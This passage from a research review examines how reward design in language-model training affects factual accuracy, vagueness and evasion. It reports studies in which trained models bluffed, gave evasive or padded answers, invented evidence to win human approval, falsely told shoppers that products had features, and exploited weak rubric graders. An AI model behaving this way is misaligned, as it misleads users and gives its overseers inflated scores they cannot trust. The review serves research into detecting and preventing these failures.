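| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Training helped, most of all at the strictest target, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed every target. The last column also shows that users who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors meets the 80% target too. The model had learned to be more cautious when given a higher target, but not how accurate a biography must be to meet a given target. The method can only keep or remove a fact, so it never replaces a year with a decade.

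*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) presents Calibration-Aware Generation, which trains a model to label which steps are reliable in the reasoning it writes before its answer. The researchers first check the claims in each step with VeriScore and label the step reliable if enough of them are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and softening or omitting the rest. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model to write the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer. The table gives averages over five tests of long answers.

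| Model | Precision before → after (%) | Recall before → after (%) | F1@K before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 73.1 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |

In the same tests, Binary RAR barely changed Qwen3-8B's F1@K, but training the model to abstain from whole answers cut the score to 30.2. This shows that making a model choose between answering and abstaining works badly for long answers.

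The labels seem to control what the model writes. Answers grew longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the opposite. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter after training. F1@K can't measure how much detail readers lost, because it only counts claims.

These methods provide good evidence that models can learn to match their claims to their confidence. The evidence that a reward can teach this is weaker, because only InFact trains on a reward for specificity, and it deals with short answers. The methods for long answers rewrite the text or train a model to imitate rewritten text.

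### Who decides what a detail is worth?

The answer with the highest expected reward can depend on how much each level of detail is worth. The table shows expected rewards for the earlier example, in which the model is 60% sure of Tolland's birth year, 90% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century, with a penalty of 1 for an error.

| Answer | Worth of 1, 0.6 and 0.1 | InFact's scale | Ellinger and Groh's scale |
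|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Decade | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Century | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

InFact's scale narrowly favours the century, which few readers would find useful. The scale depends only on an answer's place in the list, so moving from decade to century lowers the score by 0.13 however much information is lost. Measuring how far an answer narrows the possibilities is more principled, but the result depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who knows that Tolland was a twentieth-century engineer, the starting range should be 100 years, and the century would be worth zero.

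Readers also differ in how much detail they want. A genealogist may need the exact day, while a visitor reading a sign beside the bridge may be happy with the decade. *Granuscore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how fine or coarse a text is, cites research on dialogue systems in which both too much and too little detail lowered users' satisfaction. Coarser wording can also make a text easier to understand. A reward that is always higher for the finer of two correct answers would be wrong for some of these readers.

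One reply is to let readers choose how much error they will accept, as Gong and colleagues do with their target and Kalai and colleagues with their threshold. That is probably the right aim, though the trained models that Gong and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues tested followed such requests only loosely. Neither setting lets readers specify which details matter to them. A reader who wants few errors may still care a great deal about the birth year and hardly at all about the medal.

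### What the grader can't observe

A vague answer is evasive only if the model could have said more, and a grader can't tell this directly from an answer like "the 1930s". This matters less when the reward both credits detail and penalizes errors. Suppose the policy answers a question ten times. Three answers give the right year and earn 1, two give a wrong year and earn −1, and five give the right decade and earn 0.6. The average is 0.4. The five answers with a year total 1.0 less than five average answers would, and the five with the decade total 1.0 more. Training therefore shifts the policy towards the decade, even though the grader never measured the model's confidence, because the model's uncertainty led to wrong guesses that lowered the reward for giving a year.

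This stops working if the policy has already become vague. When all ten answers are "the 1930s", they all earn 0.6, so the reward doesn't push the policy back towards giving the year, even if it could give the right one. InFact's first stage of training addresses this by pushing the model towards a more specific answer. But that answer may be new to the model, and Ellinger and Groh cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it state more falsehoods.

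The alternative is to estimate beforehand what the model knows. Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers to a question and treat it as beyond the model's knowledge if none is right. In one variant of their reward, abstaining on such a question earns 1 instead of 0. But a single lucky guess in 256 counts as knowledge. Ellinger and Groh use agreement among samples, but a model can repeat the same false date every time. Any estimate made before training also goes out of date as the policy changes.

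How much a poor estimate matters depends on the stakes. *Only Say What You Know* includes a short proof for the choice between stating a claim and leaving it out. If the estimate of the model's confidence is off by at most ε, the expected loss per claim is at most

(gain from a right claim + cost of a wrong one) × ε

If a right claim earns 1, a wrong claim is penalized by 1, and the estimate is off by 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. If the penalty is 9, the loss can reach 1.0, as much as a right claim earns. The larger the penalty for an error, as with the dose of a medicine, the more accurately a designer needs to know how sure the model is.

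## Does rewarding accuracy make answers short, vague or padded?

A model that answers "the 1930s" may be honest about what it doesn't know, or it may be avoiding a penalty for being wrong. Researchers disagree about why training for accuracy often produces such evasive answers. Some think they result naturally from penalizing errors, because every added claim is another chance to be wrong and every added detail makes a claim less likely to be true. Others blame careless design. Ablations by Chen and colleagues support the second explanation, since adding a relevance term to a precision reward made the answers useful again. So does Binary RAR, which produced brief, uninformative answers only when the KL penalty was weak.

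### Three behaviours that one score confuses

Suppose a model writes, before training, "Tolland was born in 1931, designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge and won a gold medal in 1974." Training for precision could change this sentence in three ways.

| Behaviour | Example | Supported claims | What would show that it is evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying less | Leaves out the medal | Fewer | The model names the medal when someone asks about it |
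| Saying it less specifically | "Born in the 1930s" | The same number | The model gives the right year when someone asks for it |
| Adding filler | Mentions when the Golden Gate Bridge opened | More | Readers learn nothing more about Tolland from the addition |

All three can raise precision, and a count of supported claims detects only the missing medal.

Leaving out the medal or the year is honest caution if the model doesn't know that detail. To tell caution from evasion, researchers would have to estimate what the model knows, for instance by asking for Tolland's birth year twenty times, and compare that with what the biography includes. They would also have to require an answer each time, since a model that has learned to be evasive may decline the direct question too. Honest caution gives a model no reason to add filler, but people have to judge what counts as filler. A sentence about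 how suspension bridges work might help one reader and waste another's time.

None of the experiments below measures all of this, although several measure part of it.

### True claims lost along with the false ones

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models with an all-or-nothing reward. A long answer earned 1 if reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for garbled text and thin content. The models often learned to avoid errors by giving "overly brief or uninformative answers".

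The table shows the number of claims per answer and the share that were correct, before and after training. Multiplying the two gives the last column.

| Test | Model | Claims | Correct (%) | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2 → 94.0 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| FACTS Grounding | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FActScore biographies | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
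| FActScore biographies | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Qwen3-4B appears to be honestly cautious when writing biographies. It dropped about ten incorrect claims per biography and added one correct claim, even though it declined roughly 30% of the requests. This result is fragile, however, since a second version averaged just 2.7 correct claims when the grader scored only its final answer and not a summary of its reasoning.

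On FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B lost seven correct claims per answer and fewer than two incorrect ones. The model's lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for losing correct claims, because the request includes the document that contains the answer. Some of those claims may have been unnecessary, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

Shorter answers can also be more accurate without any better choice of claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows this with ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies and split them into claims. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, predicted which claims were true. They trained the model on biographies rebuilt from the claims predicted to be true, or on a refusal if none were left. Precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, while the average biography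 shrank from 63 claims to about 10.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on equally short biographies made of randomly chosen claims. This copy's precision was 53.4%, and it refused about as often. So roughly half of the improvement came from shorter training texts and refusals, and the rest came from choosing better claims.

The chosen claims were also vaguer, as expected, since vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The researchers compared the probe with a filter that kept claims supported by Wikipedia. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted "Raumer published books", and only the filter accepted "He was made a professor at the University of Halle".

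Two people then rated the detail in 100 of the trained model's biographies, ignoring whether the claims were true:

- 0 for a refusal or nothing beyond the trivial, such as "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence"
- 1 for a vague or clumsy answer that leaves gaps a reader would want filled
- 2 for a solid answer with many details

The average detail rating was 0.95, or 1.145 without the 17 refusals. Both raters gave 71% of the biographies a score of at least 1, and 37% a score of 2. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can judge level of detail fairly consistently. They didn't rate the original model's biographies, which the paper describes as always quite detailed.

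*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* argues that vague answers are "not necessarily bad", because they tell the reader more than a refusal would. That is right when the model doesn't know the details. But the raters saw only the text, so their scores can't show whether the model could have given more detail.

### Three remedies for thin answers

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep answers informative. One, a penalty for thin content, was part of their main reward, and they tested the other two as alternatives.

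| Remedy | Rule | Effect on claims | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-density penalty | Subtract 0.2 for a bare answer, 0.1 for one with some extra detail and nothing for a rich one | Fell by 32% to 62%, as in the table above | Rose on every test |
| Win rate | Add 1 if a judge finds the answer more informative than the original model's | No meaningful increase | Stayed high |
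| Claim ratio | Add the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to 1 | Rose late in training | Lowest of the three on all three tests |

The density penalty was too weak, probably because a bare answer still earns more than a rich one unless the model is already very accurate. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a bare answer with two claims earns an average of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 after the penalty, while a rich answer with ten earns 0.60. At 98% per claim, the rich answer earns 0.82 and the bare one 0.76.

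The judge in the win-rate method was told to ignore accuracy, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it still preferred the trained model's short answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors. The claim ratio is flawed because it counts false claims as well as true ones. Once an answer contains one error, further false claims raise the ratio without adding any penalty.

Wang and colleagues conclude that detail and accuracy are in fundamental tension. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because they combined an all-or-nothing reward with no KL penalty. Dymetman's analysis suggests that this combination would lead a model to give a few safe answers. Chen and colleagues, who kept the penalty and gave partial credit, raised both precision and the number of supported claims. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the penalty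 or the partial credit explains the different results.

### Approval can make answers vague too

Rewarding accuracy can't be the only cause of vagueness, because models also become vaguer under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards human approval. The reward in RLHF comes from people's ratings or, more often, from a reward model trained to predict them.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for its truth. The table lists the paper's four forms of bullshit and how much each rose after training, apparently in percentage points. Marketplace simulates a shopping assistant, BullshitEval covers 100 kinds of assistant, and Political Neutrality consists of political questions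 and statements.

| Form | Meaning | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead, such as a fund's past returns without its risks | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

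A language model, o3-mini, judged which answers contained each form. It matched the majority verdict of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the rises of 4 to 10 points are hard to trust. The Marketplace rises are too large to dismiss for this reason, but the data and the trained models came from the same earlier study, so the effect may be strongest there.

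Rewarding approval made the shopping assistant's answers bolder as well as vaguer. When it had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed in 84.5% of cases that the feature was there, up from 20.9%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model had become less likely to report the truth, though its beliefs had not become much less accurate.

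Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, did the most harm to customers' decisions, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after training. Weasel words did no measurable harm after training. A reward that checks claims one at a time would miss paltering because each claim is true.

Graders' preferences may explain part of the vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to 100 mostly scientific questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. One example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Reward models favored the vague version much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's in over half of the cases. General language models used as judges had a similar bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues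 suggest that vague statements receive fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

This bias is at least partly a design fault. Further training the reward models on pairs in which the vague answer was worse reduced their disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 points and hardly changed their scores on a general test of reward models.

### Wrong answers that sound right

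Rewarding approval may also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one based on general preferences and the other on people's verdicts about similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

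People then judged the answers, with 3 minutes for a story question and 10 for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong human verdicts (%) | Wrong answers that people accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

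The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The story model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple tests.

Wen and colleagues present this as the result of ordinary training practice, but researchers who later examined the code dispute that. The stories run to about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and the training program cut them off after 482, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. When the critics gave the full story to both, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they left the missing text out for both, accuracy was lower than with the full story, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. The newer model or the added reasoning may therefore explain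 part of the difference from the original result.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that such cut-offs are common and that withholding the story simulates people who have no time to check a long source. The original result is therefore poor evidence about well-built RLHF, but it is still a plausible warning about what happens when neither the model nor the grader has the evidence, which is common with open-ended questions.

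### Graders that penalize honest hedges

If graders penalize admissions of doubt, they should push models away from caution. Several tests have found that they do.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The LLM judges had a reference answer to compare with, so the phrases shouldn't have mattered. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers as originally written, but only 47.8% with the hedges added. The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was right.

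Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a good grader should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The bias extends to less factual tasks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave hedged job-interview answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276.

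Penalizing hedges doesn't necessarily make answers more specific. Suppose a model is unsure of Tolland's birth year. If it writes "I think she was born in 1931", it risks a penalty for "I think". It can avoid the penalty by stating "1931" flatly, which is a bluff, or by writing "she was born in the twentieth century", which is vague but sounds confident. Together with the bias toward broad claims that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, penalizing hedges could discourage the most informative honest answer while still favoring the bluff and the vague answer.

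The problem seems fixable. Fein and colleagues identified a direction corresponding to hedging in each reward model's activations and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score a direct answer higher where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, and a hedged one higher where they hadn't. A designer who uses a model to score relevance or overall quality should therefore test it on hedged answers before training.

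### Equal rewards, opposite results

The size of a reward at the start of training doesn't determine what a model will learn. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show this in *Honesty Is a Race* with tasks in which one answer is always safe, such as saying whether a program is correct. If the model says "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm the bug. If it says "correct", the checker can't confirm that, but the model still gets a reward.

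Let b be the payment for the safe verdict, r the payment for a confirmed bug and p the model's chance of finding a valid one. On a buggy program, saying "correct" is a bluff. If k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, a bluff's expected advantage (without dividing by the standard deviation) is

((n − k) ÷ n) × (b − p × r)

Training therefore favours bluffing when b is greater than p × r, and honest attempts when p × r ÷ b is above 1.

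Bottman and Oblomkov then compared two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start. One rewarded an honest attempt only if the checker confirmed it. The other, a lottery, rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. Most of these comparisons used logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from a set of rules.

With the ratio at 0.95, slightly in favour of bluffing, all four models trained with the checker became less honest at first and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible. Every model trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. The checker rewards improvement, so the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. The lottery rewards valid and invalid attempts equally, so it does not train the model to make better ones. Honesty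 survives if attempts improve before bluffs replace them, which is the race the title refers to.

The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart, since a probe fitted before training continued to separate them well. Similar evidence could distinguish evasion from ignorance in a biography.

The same rule applies to abstention, where "I don't know" is the safe answer. On school mathematics problems, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering is worthwhile until the penalty for an error reaches about 2.3. The tested ratios correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. The model kept answering at 3 but almost stopped at 9, although it could have solved most of the problems.

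Raising the reward for the risky answer also helps only up to a point. With the ratio at 3, two programming models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. Starting with a high reward and reducing it after the model had improved worked better. One model trained this way stayed at least 89% honest at a ratio of 0.95, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

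For biographies, the safe answer is a vague claim or an omission, and the risky one is a specific claim. It is uncertain whether a model trained on biographies would also turn to safe answers first and get better at risky ones later. Practice improves a model's logic, but it can't teach a model a birth year it has never seen. If the success rate can't rise, a specific claim may be more like a lottery ticket, with odds that practice doesn't change. Wang and colleagues did find a similar order of events on short factual questions. MiMo-7B's wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, mainly because it learned to decline, and its accuracy rose only later. Stopping the experiment at step 40 would have made the training look more evasive than it turned out to be.

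### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence suggests that penalizing errors does create pressure towards safe answers, and that the designer's choices determine how strong it is. Nobody has shown whether a good design can remove the evasion and leave only the caution. An experiment could test this directly:

1. Choose several thousand facts about people, each with more and less specific versions. Before training, ask the model for each fact twenty times and record the most specific version it reliably gets right.
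2. Train copies of the model with different rewards: precision alone, precision with a relevance check, an all-or-nothing reward with weak and strong KL penalties, and a reward that gives more credit for more specific answers. Add one copy trained on human approval. Repeat each run several times and continue until the answers stop changing.
3. Have each copy write biographies. For every fact that the model knew, record whether the biography states it fully, states it more vaguely, leaves it out or gets it wrong. People who don't know which reward produced a biography should count the filler.
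4. Ask for each fact again, requiring an answer, to check that the model still knows it.
5. Compare the rewards at equal error rates, so that a reward can't look less evasive simply by tolerating more mistakes.

Suppose the model knows six of the ten facts about Tolland exactly, knows only the decade of a seventh and knows nothing about the other three. A cautious biography would give the six facts in full, give the decade of the seventh and leave out the rest. If every reward that achieves a low error rate also makes the model omit some of the six or state them vaguely, evasion is a side effect of rewarding accuracy. If even one such reward leads the model to give all six in full without adding filler, the evasive answers under the other rewards result from how those rewards are designed.

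## Is the grader or the rubric to blame when scores rise and answers worsen?

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving if the grader credits criteria that the answers don't meet. It can also rise under a perfect grader if the rubric has no criteria about padding or false statements. Developers will look for a better grader or change the criteria, depending on which they blame. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI.

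### One grader for training, three for checking

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but took no part in the training. On a sample of answers from before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

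Because the rubrics were identical, any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's came from the graders. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

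If answers gain credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Questions | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the new credit was undeserved. The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy doesn't solve the problem.

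The rates for the strong grader are harder to interpret, because some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

Other researchers have planted faults in graders and shown that these faults can cause reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into a grader and tests whether the policy learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps.

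The same review describes a limit to what better graders can do. In one experiment, graders that reasoned before scoring seemed harder to game, but the policy had learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains on the combined verdicts of several graders, although a policy could still exploit any weakness they share.

### How answers get credit they don't deserve

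Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, then sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are about Agnes Tolland.

| Grader's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names her bridge and gives its opening year" | "She designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge." |
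| Infers something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | "Says that she studied engineering at Leeds" | "After graduating from Leeds, she worked on railway viaducts." |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Explains that her damper stops long decks swaying in the wind" | "Her work dealt with bridges and wind." |

All three errors favour vague or incomplete answers. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, which suggests that clearer criteria could help too. For example, splitting the criterion about the bridge's name and year into two would prevent an answer that gives only one of them from getting credit for both.

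Developers can detect some of this without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In the weak-grader runs, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap is a useful signal for when to stop training, but it can't reveal a bad rubric because it measures only progress towards meeting that rubric.

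### Higher scores for worse answers

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

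| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics are a plausible cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. We would expect this pattern from a reward that measures coverage and barely penalizes false claims.

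However, the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each setting only once. They report that ratings fell less on HealthBench's questions and call this consistent with its more balanced rubrics, which give 76% of their weight to presence. But HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller decline, because the model was trained on the other rubrics and the judges who rated its answers saw no rubric.

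The judges were all language models, and their prompt told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, giving 5 points for one or two false claims and 1 point for five or more. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if the share of its claims that are false hasn't changed. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened. As answers to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. More false claims are still bad for a patient, but writing more at the same level of accuracy is a different fault from becoming less accurate.

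Answers also worsened less with a stronger grader. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. In this experiment, replacing the grader removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. Faults in the rubrics and the strong grader's remaining errors would have to explain the rest.

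### Dangerous errors that don't change the score

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence against the rubrics in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

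A grader then scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as

discrimination = share of pairs where the original scores higher + half the share of ties

A rubric that always penalizes the error scores 1, and one that never does scores 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599, and those of HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. The original answer won most comparisons for only three of the thirteen kinds of error. Wrong doses and thresholds (such as a blood pressure target) were among the hardest errors to detect, although clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered.

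Two other graders, tested on HealthBench, also produced ties more often than any other result, which suggests gaps in the criteria. In a separate test on answers known to be right or wrong, criteria about specific facts contributed most to telling the two apart. Removing them lowered discrimination on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a rubric criterion for each kind of error. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated. The second used a search engine to check claims one by one. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given the original answer and the one with an inserted error the same score, this method flagged the error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged claims in 55% of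 the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so it is unclear how often the method would penalize a good answer.

A rubric can also reward a falsehood directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that can't be answered from the evidence. In one case, an answer that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one.

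### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames neither the grader nor the criteria, but the way the reward adds the criteria up. If a medical answer omits the advice to call an ambulance, it can win the lost points back with reminders to rest and drink water. The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care:

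reward = total weight of the groups that count ÷ total weight of all groups

Grouping criteria changes which improvements earn the most reward. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each of which the model meets 90% of the time, and one hard criterion that it meets 20% of the time. If the criteria are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. Raising the hard criterion to 30% increases that chance by about 8 points, while raising an easy one to 100% increases it by only about 2. If the reward instead added up the three criteria with equal weights, either improvement would earn the same.

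The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its ordinary HealthBench score. It also tested the model on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Physicians' criteria (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
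| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria added up, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training the model on the sum of its criteria scores raised its HealthBench score but halved its score on the physicians' criteria. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

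Grouping the criteria, while keeping their wording and the training grader the same, recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that the method of combining criteria matters. The benefit may not depend on the strict all-or-nothing rule, because giving partial credit within each group worked about as well. So did one overall rating, the implicit aggregation that gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results.

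Every version still did much worse than the original model on the physicians' criteria. For this medical task, fine-tuning on the example answers released with the rubrics, without any reinforcement learning, worked better than any of the rubric rewards. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3%, although its score on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, fell.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives a reason to distrust model judges that compare answers without a rubric. In science, one judge preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained on summed criteria in 90.3% of comparisons, while another did so in 1.2%. Both preferred the original in medicine and the trained model in writing and dialogue. The medical result of Mahmoud and colleagues may therefore not apply to other subjects, and a different panel of judges might have produced a different result in science.

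### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, because the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step. The grader scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

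Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping each criterion with probability f has two effects on an answer's advantage:

average advantage = (1 − f) × advantage under the full rubric

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squares of each criterion's contribution

Suppose half the criteria disappear. If all of an answer's advantage of 1 comes from one criterion, the variance of that advantage is 0.25. If it comes from ten criteria that contribute 0.1 each, the variance is 0.025. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that excels on a single criterion than from one that is better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

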